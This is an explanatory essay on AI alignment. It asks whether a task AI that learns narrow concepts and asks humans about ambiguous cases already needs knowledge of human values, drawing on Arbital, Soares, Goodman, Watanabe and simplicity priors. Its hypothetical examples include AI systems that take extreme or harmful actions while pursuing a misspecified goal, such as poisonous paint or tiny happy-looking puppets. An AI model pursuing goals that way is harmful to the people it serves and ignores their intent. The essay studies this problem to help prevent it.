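# Whether recognizing a case as ambiguous already requires knowing what humans value

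## Learning a task narrowly and asking about the rest

One ambition in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, has been to give a machine a complete account of human values to act on. A more modest proposal is to teach the machine one limited job from examples and have it stop and ask a person whenever a new case could go either way. Then nobody has to work out everything that people care about, let alone write it down. This proposal is open to doubt because any new case differs from the examples in countless ways, nearly all of them trivial. A machine that can tell which differences deserve a question may already know much of what people value, which its designers hoped not to have to teach it.

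### Why settle for a limited task

A *task AI* carries out limited tasks that a user gives it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a genie and contrasted it with a sovereign. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*, a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits, while a sovereign acts autonomously toward goals that may be very long-range. Bostrom thought the difference between them was small.

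A sovereign needs the complete account of human values, because it acts without waiting for anyone's instructions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explains why that account is hard to get in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and the system would have to extend those answers to population ethics and to technologies that nobody has foreseen. Christiano contrasts this with a system that learns what a person is trying to do at the moment, like scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Soares (2015) adds in *The Value Learning Problem* that an almost complete account may be worth very little if human values have many dimensions and a failure along one of them can destroy nearly everything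 worth having.

A limited task avoids much of this. Because it ends, the system needs only bounded effort and power. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad, human-like competence) also suggests that "cure cancer" without killing patients, though hard to specify, may be easier to specify than everything people value. The user can also answer questions before and during the work, but this helps only if the system recognizes when a situation is ambiguous.

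Writers on this subject consider even limited tasks hard. The running example in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and just that. The system must not paint everything else pink to be sure of catching every car, choose a poisonous paint because it costs less, or run over someone standing in the way. *Task-directed AGI* describes the change from a sovereign to a task-based AGI as one from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

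Christiano doubts that the saving is real. In an exchange with Yudkowsky beneath that article, he argues that a system can't really carry out instructions without being able to predict its user about equally well. Following an order like "do no harm" seems to require predicting what the user would call a harm. Yudkowsky replies that some parts of what people want are far easier to learn than others. On this view, a cautious system could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of machine-made burritos on society.

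The same disagreement has recurred over instruction-following systems. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* argues that instruction-following is much easier than full value alignment and more likely to succeed. A commenter objected that people want a system to do what they mean, which depends on their values, so perfect obedience might be the same as knowing those values.

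### Four rules for seven numbers

Conservative learning is one way to try for the saving. A *conservative concept* is a rule learned from examples that is simple and accepts as few new cases as possible. Yudkowsky introduces the idea in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* with a guessing game. Somebody has a category of numbers in mind. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules get all seven right:

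| Rule | New numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Every other odd number, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

"Odd numbers" is the simplest rule, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule would choose it. But it accepts infinitely many numbers that have little in common with 3 or 19 apart from being odd. Adding the range makes the rule a few words longer and cuts the new cases to five. The prime rule is a little more complicated still, and it excludes 9 and 15. The bare list is the narrowest possible rule, but it isn't simple, since it just repeats the data, and it will never accept anything new. So a conservative learner should choose one of the two middle rules. That choice may well be wrong, since the person may have meant all odd numbers. The examples can't show whether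 they did, because all three rejected numbers are even.

Couldn't one get the same result by penalizing false positives, that is, cases which the rule accepts and the person would reject? A commenter beneath Yudkowsky's article suggested roughly this score, where the lowest total wins:

100(1 − λ) × FP + (1 − λ) × FN + λ × C

Here FP is the rate of wrongly accepted cases, FN the rate of wrongly rejected ones, C a penalty for complexity, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much complexity counts. The score treats a wrong acceptance as a hundred times worse than a wrong rejection. This weighting has no effect on the seven numbers, because none of the four rules makes a mistake on them. The first two terms are zero, so "odd numbers" gets the best score on complexity alone. The mistakes that matter are on cases that nobody has labeled. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky makes the related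 point that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, so the system has to stay very close to the accepted examples.

Learning theory has a stricter notion. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) defines a conservative classifier as the smallest concept consistent with the training set, for use where no false positives are acceptable. "Smallest" means smallest among the concepts the learner may choose from, so the result depends on which concepts those are. Among the first three rules in the table, the smallest is "primes from 3 to 19". If the learner may also choose the bare list, that becomes the smallest, and it is safe but useless. Rules like that have to be excluded, and Yudkowsky's version does so by requiring simplicity.

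### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's next example, unlike the one with numbers, could hurt someone. The burrito problem is to get a task AI to make a real burrito, not just something that looks like one, and to make it safe to eat. The designers show the system five burritos and five non-burritos, and none of the non-burritos contains botulinum toxin.

Suppose the system learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups. That rule may accept almost anything made of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Botulinum toxin is mostly made of those elements too. The examples don't require the system to add "and not poisonous", because the rule already sorts all ten correctly.

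The designers could try to fix this by including a burrito with botulinum toxin, labeled as bad, but the system may then learn to avoid botulinum and still accept ricin. If they include ricin as well, it may still accept radioactive iodine-131. With this approach, the designers have to anticipate every way a burrito could kill someone.

With a conservative concept, they can hope to skip that work. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a rule that stays close to what they have in common will exclude ricin even if nobody has thought of ricin. The system also doesn't need a concept of poison, which would be awkward to teach. Arbital's *Value-laden* gives "poison" as an example of a *value-laden category*, one whose boundary an agent cannot draw reliably without information about human goals. Some people would call vodka a poison and others wouldn't, and biology can't settle who is right.

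A poisoned burrito and a good one can look the same on camera, so the narrow rule has to apply to burritos in the system's model of the world, not to images of them. The same caution can extend to plans. A conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them, as people usually do, instead of building the burrito with nanomachines. If nanomachines have a real advantage, the system can flag that step and show it to the user before taking it.

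Yudkowsky offers this as one of several safety measures. A powerful enough search through everything a narrow rule accepts might still find something dangerous.

### Widening the rule by asking

Because the rule is narrow, it also excludes good things. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. The simplest concept may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce. The smallest concept covers only the 10,000 in the training set, and since the system can't copy any of those to the precision of its scans, it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver. A useful concept lies somewhere in between. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what a "reasonable" one would be, or whether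 conservative concepts form a natural kind.

A system that has learned too narrow a rule can ask questions to find one that is wide enough. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that fits the training examples. A new case is *ambiguous* if hypotheses that fit the examples about equally well classify it differently. A *query* is a question that the system puts to a human instead of deciding the case itself. Arbital describes a situation where several simple concepts fit the data, some perhaps much simpler than others, as with a set of tank photographs in which the weather varied with the presence of tanks. The system should notice this and check which concept the user had in mind. Taylor and colleagues add that it should query "only when necessary", and later learners that can answer "I don't know" try to do this.

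The same test also shows when no question is needed. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) concerns learning a visual concept from one positive image and a few negative ones. The learner can classify a new image without identifying the concept, as long as all the remaining hypotheses give that image the same label.

The four number rules show how much a query can help. At the start, the only numbers all four accept are 3, 5, 13 and 19. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases, which here is just the useless bare list. So the system asks about 7. If the person accepts it, the bare list is ruled out. The other three rules also accept 11 and 17, so one answer adds three numbers. Next the system asks about 9. A yes eliminates the prime rule and adds 9 and 15, while a no eliminates both odd-number rules and leaves the primes. Two questions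 have produced a rule that can do something, but they were good questions because somebody had already written down the four rules.

*Agile Deliberation* (2025) works this way to help people build image classifiers for subjective concepts. The user starts with a definition, the system retrieves borderline images, and the user's labels and comments inform a revised definition. The designers decided against a standard method, which picks images to which the classifier gives a probability near 50 percent, because the vision-language models they use can be highly confident about images that people find ambiguous and uncertain about images that people find clear.

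### Knowing what to ask and knowing the answer

A friend shopping for a household finds that its usual milk has sold out. The remaining cartons differ from the usual one in brand, cap color, shelf position and fat content. The friend phones to ask whether skimmed milk will do. The friend doesn't know the answer, but knows that the household might care about the fat content and won't care about the shelf position.

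That is *knowledge of what matters*, or knowing which differences between cases could change a human's verdict. *Knowledge of the verdict* is knowing what a human would decide about a case once someone has pointed out the difference. The household knows the verdict as soon as it hears the word "skimmed", even if nobody there had thought to mention fat content. The friend learns the verdict from the phone call, but makes the call because they already know that the difference could change the verdict.

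An AI can predict a side effect without knowing whether people would care about it. Arbital gives the example of a cancer cure that raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 percent, which probably isn't very important, or raises serotonin by 5 percent, which noticeably alters the patient's mood. An AI with an excellent model of human biology could predict both changes, but it couldn't tell from the biology alone which one to ask the patient about. Once told about a change, the patient could easily say whether it matters.

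Designers can supply some knowledge of what matters by hand. In another of Arbital's examples, programmers teach a system the category "person". They label Alice, Bob and Carol as people and rocks and shoes as not people, and they tell the system to check with the users about chimpanzees, dolphins and the AI itself. But they forget cryonically suspended brains, which people have frozen in the hope of later revival. By many natural measures, such a brain resembles a rock more than it resembles Alice, so the system may well classify it as not a person without asking the users.

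Proponents of task AI never promised that it would need no knowledge of human values. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* asks for "as much value identification as is needed" to give the system some idea of which outcomes the user would find acceptable, but doesn't specify how much that is. Can a system pick out the cases worth asking about without already having the knowledge that asking was meant to replace? If it needs some of that knowledge, how much, and who supplies it?

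## The system that asks about wind before it asks about brains

Soares raised this worry in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) with an example about wind and brains. The paper was the last of six reports on the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The designers of the system in the example want it to learn what people value in general, which is more ambitious than building a task AI, but a task AI that makes burritos would have the same difficulty.

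The system builds a causal model of its world, predicts the outcome of each possible action, rates those outcomes and takes the action with the highest-rated outcome. It learns to rate outcomes from labeled examples. These include real cases of happy people, which the programmers rated highly, and real cases of pointless suffering, which they rated poorly.

The simplest pattern in these examples may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are very valuable. Cheap animatronics, the moving puppets found in theme parks, also fit that pattern. The programmers could correct this by adding an example of a smiling puppet with a low rating, but Soares finds it entirely plausible that they would forget, because the point is too obvious to occur to them.

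Soares writes that the system itself must identify "new plausibly-relevant dimensions" on which it has no training data, and then ask its operators about them. But it could easily spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and only ask whether brains are necessary long after the programmers have lost interest. People "obviously" care more about whether the human-shaped things have brains than about whether they are standing on a mountain, but this may not be obvious to the system.

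An overlooked feature does more damage here than in an ordinary classifier, because the system searches for the highest-rated outcome it can reach. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose the objective is to have as many happy-looking, human-shaped objects as possible. Nearly all such objects in human experience have been about two meters tall and have had the moral worth of a person. The system can produce far more of them if they are tiny, and the smallest objects that can mimic happiness have very little moral worth.

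Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell that makes it doubtful that programmers could write down every feature that might matter. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. In a simulation with all the features that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the printed tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

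### The objection as an argument

Soares tells this as a story about a tiresome machine. As an argument, it might go like this:

1. Training examples leave many features unsettled, meaning that the examples can't show whether those features matter.
2. People will answer far fewer questions than there are unsettled features.
3. A safe system must therefore give priority to the unsettled features that could change a person's verdict.
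4. Neither the examples nor logic alone can pick out those features.
5. Only knowledge of what humans value can pick them out.
6. So a system that asks the right questions already knows what humans value.

If the conclusion is true, asking saves the designers nothing.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares stops short of this claim, treating the matter as an open problem and suggesting two approaches. Researchers could study how people learn concepts from very few examples, or they might find "some other compact criterion" for spotting ambiguities. In an early draft, Soares only hoped for a compact criterion. He added references on human learning after a reader pointed out that cognitive scientists had been studying much the same problem. If a compact criterion exists and makes no use of human values, the fifth premise is false.

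### Thirty features that never changed

Suppose 30 yes/no features had the same value in every training example. Any combination of them might matter, so there are 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible sets of features that matter. One set contains only "has a brain", another only "is standing in the wind", and another both. The set could also be empty, and then the system can ignore all 30. The examples fit every set equally well.

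But if a programmer can say whether each feature matters, the system needs only 30 questions to narrow the billion sets down to one, because each answer halves the number remaining. At a week per feature, brains would come up in week 30 at the latest, or after about 15 weeks on average if the order were random. That is slow but manageable for a patient programmer.

But nobody gives the system a list of only 30 features. With 10,000 unsettled features, a week for each would take 192 years. Even at a minute each, the programmer would need about 21 eight-hour days to answer. Some features also matter only in combination. A car parked in full sun is harmless, and so is a child asleep in a car, but the two together are dangerous. Even 30 features can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

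Wind is a poor example of an unsettled feature. Real footage of happy and unhappy people would show some on windy beaches and others indoors, some in Nepal and others in the Netherlands. The ratings would not vary with wind or elevation, so the examples would suggest that ordinary differences in either don't matter. A system that asked only about features that never varied in the footage could skip both and might ask about brains sooner.

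But the question about brains would be one of many. Everyone in the footage was also born on Earth, weighs less than a ton, has blood that contains iron, and lived after the invention of the camera. The system would even have to ask about wind again, at speeds in which nobody has ever filmed a person standing. The first premise therefore still holds, although it needs better examples than Soares gave.

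The list of features can also change as the system learns. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond by labeling each outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a model of physics with protons, neutrons and electrons in place of atoms, its model may no longer contain anything the labels describe, which would reopen a question the programmers had settled.

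Taylor and colleagues discuss a partial remedy called "inductive ambiguity identification". A Bayesian classifier tracks how probable different settings of its variables are, given the data. If one variable represents how much brains matter, and the examples don't show how much they do, the classifier will automatically be unsure about a smiling puppet and can ask. But a classifier with a variable for wind and none for brains will be unsure about wind instead. Taylor and colleagues write that "the trick is having the right variables", and they consider this quite difficult in practice.

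### Which five percent matters

The fifth premise needs the most support, since it rules out every source of guidance except human values. Yudkowsky offers some support on Arbital, arguing that "important" is value-laden. A system that measured the importance of a cancer cure's side effects by their size would score a 5 percent rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone the same as a 5 percent rise in serotonin, though only the second would noticeably change the patient's mood.

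Yudkowsky puts this more generally. The patient is described by variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which the cure shifts from x₁, x₂, x₃ to x₁′, x₂′, x₃′. If we assume, as a simplification, that people have a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are), a variable is important if the function scores it directly or if changing it changes the expected score. Serotonin would usually be important for the second reason, since few people care about their serotonin apart from what it does to them.

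Unlimited utility functions are possible, and they depend on different variables. A system could know everything about how those variables affect each other and still not know which function people have, or therefore which changes are important. Yudkowsky relates this to David Hume's distinction between what is the case and what ought to be.

People easily miss this because they use "common sense" for two different abilities. A chess program has a kind of common sense about when not to fight for the center of the board. An advanced system could likewise acquire excellent common sense about what each substance does to a human body, but it wouldn't necessarily prefer that the body go on working. Yudkowsky compares "bad side effect", which seems like a simple idea to people, to a "deceptively simple-looking function call", a short command in a program that runs a lot of code hidden elsewhere.

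Values also affect how large a change has to be before it matters. Yudkowsky's example is a computer simulation of a human brain. The brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow and the simulation can't match the original exactly. It should not develop epilepsy or become psychopathic, but many smaller differences would be fine. Facts about neurons alone don't determine which differences are acceptable, because that depends on what people want from the simulation.

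This is a good argument that a system can't work out what is important from biology, but a weaker one that it can't find out at all, because there are also facts about what people care about. Patients complain to their doctors about their moods, but hardly any complain about a slightly raised level of thyroid-stimulating hormone. A system that could predict patients' behavior as well as it predicts how their livers function would detect this difference.

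Soares accepts this point. A system with a refined enough model of humans may already have the data to deduce that they are more likely to care about brains than about a nearby breeze, if someone asks it the right question. The difficulty is then to make the system use what it knows. Soares compares this to how people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

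So the hormone example only partly supports the fifth premise. The system needs information about human values to tell the two changes apart, but its designers may not have to write that information down, or even know it themselves, if the system can learn it by observing people.

### Two properties and sixteen predicates

The system could perhaps avoid the question of importance by asking about whichever new cases least resemble its examples, but it would need a measure of resemblance, and logic doesn't provide one. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in what he called the ugly duckling theorem, which implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, unless something other than logic makes some properties count for more.

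In a simple example, each object either has a brain or lacks one, and is either in the wind or in still air. That gives four kinds of object: a person in still air, a person in the wind, a puppet in still air and a puppet in the wind. A predicate is anything one can say about an object using just these two properties. A predicate can be true or false of each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that is true of everything and one that is true of nothing.

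Now compare a person in still air with each of the other three kinds:

| Compared with | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| A person in the wind | Has a brain; has a brain or is in the wind; has a brain or is in still air; is anything at all |
| A puppet in still air | Is in still air; has a brain or is in still air; lacks a brain or is in still air; is anything at all |
| A puppet in the wind | Has a brain or is in the wind, but not both; has a brain or is in the wind; lacks a brain or is in still air; is anything at all |

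Every pair shares exactly four predicates. That includes the person in still air and the puppet in the wind, which differ in both properties.

The same thing happens with any number of kinds. If there are n kinds, there are 2^n predicates. A predicate that is true of two given kinds can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so the two kinds share 2^(n−2) predicates, a quarter of the total. Thirty yes/no features produce 2^30 kinds of object and a number of predicates that has about 323 million digits, and any two kinds still share exactly a quarter of those predicates.

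Brains and wind remain tied even if we exclude "has a brain or is in the wind, but not both" on the grounds that it isn't a proper feature. If the system counts only the two original properties, the person in still air shares one property with the person in the wind, one with the puppet in still air and none with the puppet in the wind. This is an improvement, because the puppet in the wind is now the least similar case. But the system still has no more reason to ask about the puppet in still air than about the person in the wind.

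The result also depends on which properties the system starts with. Call an object "mixed" if it has a brain or is in the wind, but not both. The pair "has a brain" and "mixed" distinguishes the same four kinds of object as "has a brain" and "in the wind". Under the new pair, the person in still air differs from the puppet in the wind only in having a brain, since both are mixed, but differs from the puppet in still air in both properties. So the puppet in the wind now looks closer to the person than the puppet in still air does, although none of the three has changed. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and "grue", an artificial color word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

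*The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) comes close to arguing that values must decide which properties count. It calls for concepts to merge with a kind of judgment that depends on values, which vary with the occasion. The ugly duckling theorem shows only that similarity needs a weighting of properties from outside logic, and values are one possible source.

A learner could also get a reason to ask about brains before wind from how features occur together in the world. Things with brains tend to have parents, breathe, eat and grow older, while standing in the wind goes along with much less. A learner that sorted things by which features tend to occur together could therefore discover that people and puppets form separate groups, without any information about what anyone cares about.

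But this method would soon go wrong elsewhere. A person's sex correlates with many other bodily features, but most people don't think it changes how bad the person's suffering is. A patient's consent to an operation may leave almost no physical trace, yet it can completely change the verdict. Statistical patterns can put some of the questions in a sensible order, so the fifth premise, that only knowledge of human values can help, is too strong. But the order isn't guaranteed to stay sensible for the questions on which people's lives depend.

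### Alike in what respect?

Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, first published in 1970, reaches the same count by a different argument. Goodman asked whether philosophers could use similarity to explain anything, and called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack".

If two things are similar whenever they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Goodman shows that counting shared properties doesn't help either, because if we treat a property as a class of things, every pair shares the same number of them. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three. In a universe of four things, any two share four classes, as in the table of people and puppets.

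Goodman then considers counting only important properties, or weighing properties by importance. This makes more sense, but importance is "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander may notice shape and color, while the pilot cares more about weight, and the passengers about ownership and destination.

Another of Goodman's examples could almost be a test for a task AI. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two seem most alike because both liquids are colorless, but anyone who is thirsty will group the first with the third. A system that had learned to serve drinks from examples of plain water might ask about the red glass and serve the acid without asking.

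Instructions have the same gap. Goodman suggests that someone who swats a fly and is then told "Do that again" could reasonably ask what to do again. The instruction could mean swatting another fly or repeating the same arm movement, since both would be similar to the first action.

A conservative concept that preserves everything the five good burritos have in common will exclude a burrito with ricin in it. But if all five were on white plates, it will also exclude a burrito on a blue plate, and nothing in the rule shows that changing the plate is safer than adding ricin. The narrow rule protects people without requiring any knowledge of what matters, but widening it efficiently takes some idea of which restrictions are pointless.

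Goodman was harsher about similarity than later psychology supports. He argued that once somebody says how two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilograms just means that they both weigh 20 kilograms. Yet the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that a precise theory of similarity can allow for context. In a simple version of his model, the similarity of two things is the total weight of the features they share, minus the total weight of the features that only one of them has.

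Suppose a person in still air has four features: human shape, a smile, a brain and still air. A person in the wind shares the first three but has wind instead of still air. A puppet in still air shares all except the brain and has a motor instead. If every feature has a weight of 1, both comparisons score 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and brains and wind are tied again. If the weight of "brain" and "motor" rises to 10, the two people score 12 − 1 − 1 = 10, while the person and the puppet score 3 − 10 − 10 = −17.

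So similarity can be well defined and useful, but the formula doesn't determine that a brain should get a weight of 10 and still air a weight of 1. Someone has to supply those weights, or the system has to learn them.

### Two things "knowing what humans value" can mean

The numbered argument ends with a system that already knows what humans value. This could mean knowledge of what matters, so that the system knows that a brain could change a person's verdict and a breeze almost certainly couldn't. Or it could mean complete knowledge of the verdict, so that the system could say what people would decide about every outcome. The steps of the argument support these readings very unequally:

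| Step | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Examples leave features unsettled | Neither reading, since this concerns the data |
| People answer few questions | Neither reading, since this concerns people's time |
| The system must give priority to features that could change a verdict | A need for knowledge of what matters |
| Examples and logic can't pick those features out | A need for some outside weighting, which may or may not come from values |
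| Only knowledge of what humans value can pick them out | At most, a need for knowledge of what matters |
| The system already knows what humans value | Follows for knowledge of what matters, but not for complete knowledge of the verdict |

On the first reading, the conclusion is fairly plausible, and supporters of task AI can accept it because they already expected to teach the system something about values. The second reading would defeat their proposal, but the argument doesn't establish it. The friend in the supermarket knew to phone about skimmed milk without knowing what the household would say.

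Knowing which features matter can require far less information than knowing what people would decide in every case. With 30 yes/no features, 30 answers are enough to say which ones matter. But the features can occur in 2^30 combinations, and if people's verdicts followed no pattern, learning them all would take more than a billion separate answers. Human verdicts do follow patterns, so the real gap is smaller. The 30 answers also assume that someone has already listed the right features, which is a large part of what the system lacks.

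An opponent could reply that the distinction isn't so clean. A feature matters if a person would decide differently about at least one pair of cases that differ only in that feature, so knowing that a feature matters means knowing something about the person's verdicts. In Soares's own example, the two kinds of knowledge nearly coincide. Anyone who knows enough about people to suspect that brains matter can also guess that people want the happy things to have brains, so a system that knows to ask about brains hardly needs the answer.

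Skimmed milk is different because households disagree about it. The friend knows that some would rather have skimmed milk than none and that others would pour it away. Similarly, a doctor who asks a new patient about penicillin allergies has learned from other patients that the answer varies and matters, but doesn't know what this patient will say. In cases like these, the system can ask instead of having to know the verdict, but it first has to learn something about people in general.

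One could also argue that knowing what matters is already part of having values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values aren't only explicit representations of how good actions or outcomes are. Some may lie in how people divide up the possibilities. On this view, a person who sorts drinks into safe and poisonous has made an evaluation before ranking any of them. A system that learned to divide up cases as people do would have learned some human values, even if it couldn't rank outcomes.

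How much the system would have to learn depends on how human values are related to one another. Yudkowsky expects a description of what is important to be long, even for a system that already has good concepts for biology. de Font-Reaulx (2025) is more optimistic in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People care about far more than their actions can ever show, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. de Font-Reaulx argues that it can, because human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. A system that models how a person reasons could then infer values from other values as well as from behavior.

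If that is right, nobody needs to tell the system about serotonin. It could learn that a patient wants to keep enjoying time with her children, combine this with what it knows about serotonin and mood, and conclude that it should ask her about the change. It would still need to learn about the children from her or from someone who knows her.

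## The tank photographs: can simplicity pick out the rival explanations?

Soares hoped that some compact criterion would identify the ambiguities worth asking about, and simplicity is an obvious candidate. Countless rules fit any set of examples, but perhaps only a few are simple. The system could list those few and ask the user which one they meant.

The usual illustration is a story about an army that wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in a forest. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. In the version Yudkowsky told in 2008, the researchers have 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of the photographs, and it sorts the other half perfectly. But in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty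 forest pictures on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks.

### A story that probably isn't true

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of this story and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or film processing. None leads back to a first-hand report.

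The tank story probably began with a question from an audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, in about 1963, on a network that could detect tanks, and suggesting that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall were working on tank recognition for the US Army at around that time, but their group already had a way of removing absolute brightness from the images. The Army then classified their final reports, which may be why nobody published a rebuttal.

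Similar mistakes do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of which parts of each image it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* considers modern image networks less likely to be misled by brightness, partly because developers often brighten and darken the training images at random. This works because the developers already know that changing a photo's brightness doesn't change whether it shows a tank. By varying the brightness, they supply some knowledge of what matters without being asked.

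### Asking which rule the user meant

In Arbital's version the weather is the other way round, with tanks on sunny days and empty forest on cloudy ones. A person looking at these photographs could see at least three things that the labels might mean: tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. The person could ask which one the user had in mind, or could produce new pictures that tell them apart. Two pictures are enough:

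| New picture | "Tank" | "Sunny day" | "Bright picture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank on a cloudy day, in dim light | Yes | No | No |
| Empty forest on a cloudy day, overexposed | No | No | Yes |

If the user accepts the first picture, they meant tanks. If they reject it, their answer to the second picture shows which of the other two rules they meant. The user doesn't need to have thought about the weather, and the system doesn't need to know why an army cares about tanks. If this works in general, simplicity can pick out the right questions, and the objection's fifth premise, that only knowledge of human values can pick them out, is false.

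Learners don't ordinarily choose their questions this way, though. Many methods assume that the learner has roughly the right idea and only needs to find the boundary. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, the forest photographs score at most 40, and the tank photographs score at least 60. A learner that has settled on "bright picture" has to find where the threshold lies between 40 and 60. It shows the user a plain gray rectangle with a brightness of 50, and the user says that this isn't a tank. It then tries 55 and 57.5. After ten such questions, it has narrowed the threshold to a range of about 0.02, just below 60.

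The user answered all ten queries correctly, but the learner's rule is as wrong as before. Arbital imagines a user who has no idea what is going on and labels every rectangle "not tanks", which teaches the system only that the light has to be quite sunny. A rectangle with a brightness of 80 would have exposed the mistake, because the user would have rejected it too. But the learner never shows the user that rectangle, because under its rule a picture that bright is certain to show a tank.

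To ask a better question, the system needs a second concept that could explain the photographs. Arbital suggests blanking out the concept that the system has already learned and seeing whether it can learn a different one. Researchers have since trained networks to do this. Another suggestion is to generate random examples of the learned concept and compare them with the real tank photographs. Random bright pictures would mostly lack tanks, so the system would detect that something was missing. But they would also lack tire tracks, trees and any smudge on the army's lens, and the system would still need some way to decide which of these to mention.

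### How much simpler is "bright" than "tank"?

A *simplicity prior* is a rule for weighting hypotheses that favors those with shorter descriptions in some language. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes as

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of symbols, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the machine that runs it, which you can think of as a programming language. A string of a million ones is simple because a very short program can print it, while a random string is complex because any program that prints it has to contain roughly the whole string. Ray Solomonoff, who founded this approach to prediction, gave each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

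Suppose "bright picture" takes 50 bits to describe in some language, "sunny day" 500 and "tank" 2,000. "Bright picture" then gets 2^1950 times the weight of "tank". A system that asked only when two rules were about equally probable would never ask about tanks. To ask about them, it would have to consider every fairly simple rule.

That requires a cutoff. If the system considers everything up to 2,000 bits, it has about 2^2001 programs to check. If those programs sorted photographs at random, labels on 100 photographs would eliminate all but about one in 2^100, leaving about 2^1901. The number of distinct rules is smaller, since many programs crash or duplicate each other. Even so, the list is short only if the description of "tank" is short. In a language that already has a word for tanks, that description might take 20 bits.

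### Green emeralds and grue ones

So the outcome depends on the language, and it is hard to say which language is right. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a two-line program prints zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros followed by endless ones takes about six lines because it has to count. A simplicity prior based on Python would therefore assign a higher probability to another zero than to a one. But somebody could build a machine with "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic instruction, and there the endless zeros would need the longer program.

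Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after Goodman's word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, but if all are grue, it will be blue.

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words you start with. "Grue" looks more complicated to us because we have to mention observation to define it. Suppose "bleen" means blue if already observed and green if not. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if already observed and bleen if not, so "green" would seem contrived to them. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, just as it left brains and wind tied in the ugly duckling theorem.

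Supporters of simplicity priors have a partial answer in the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because a program written for one machine will run on the other with a translator added in front of the program. The translator's length is fixed, however long x is. Hutter writes that changing the machine changes the complexity "only" (his quotation marks) by an additive constant.

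A translator of 1,000 bits is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but not for a choice between "bright" and "tank". *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that an additive constant in the complexity becomes a multiplicative constant in the prior. A difference of 1,000 bits can therefore change a rule's weight by a factor of 2^1000.

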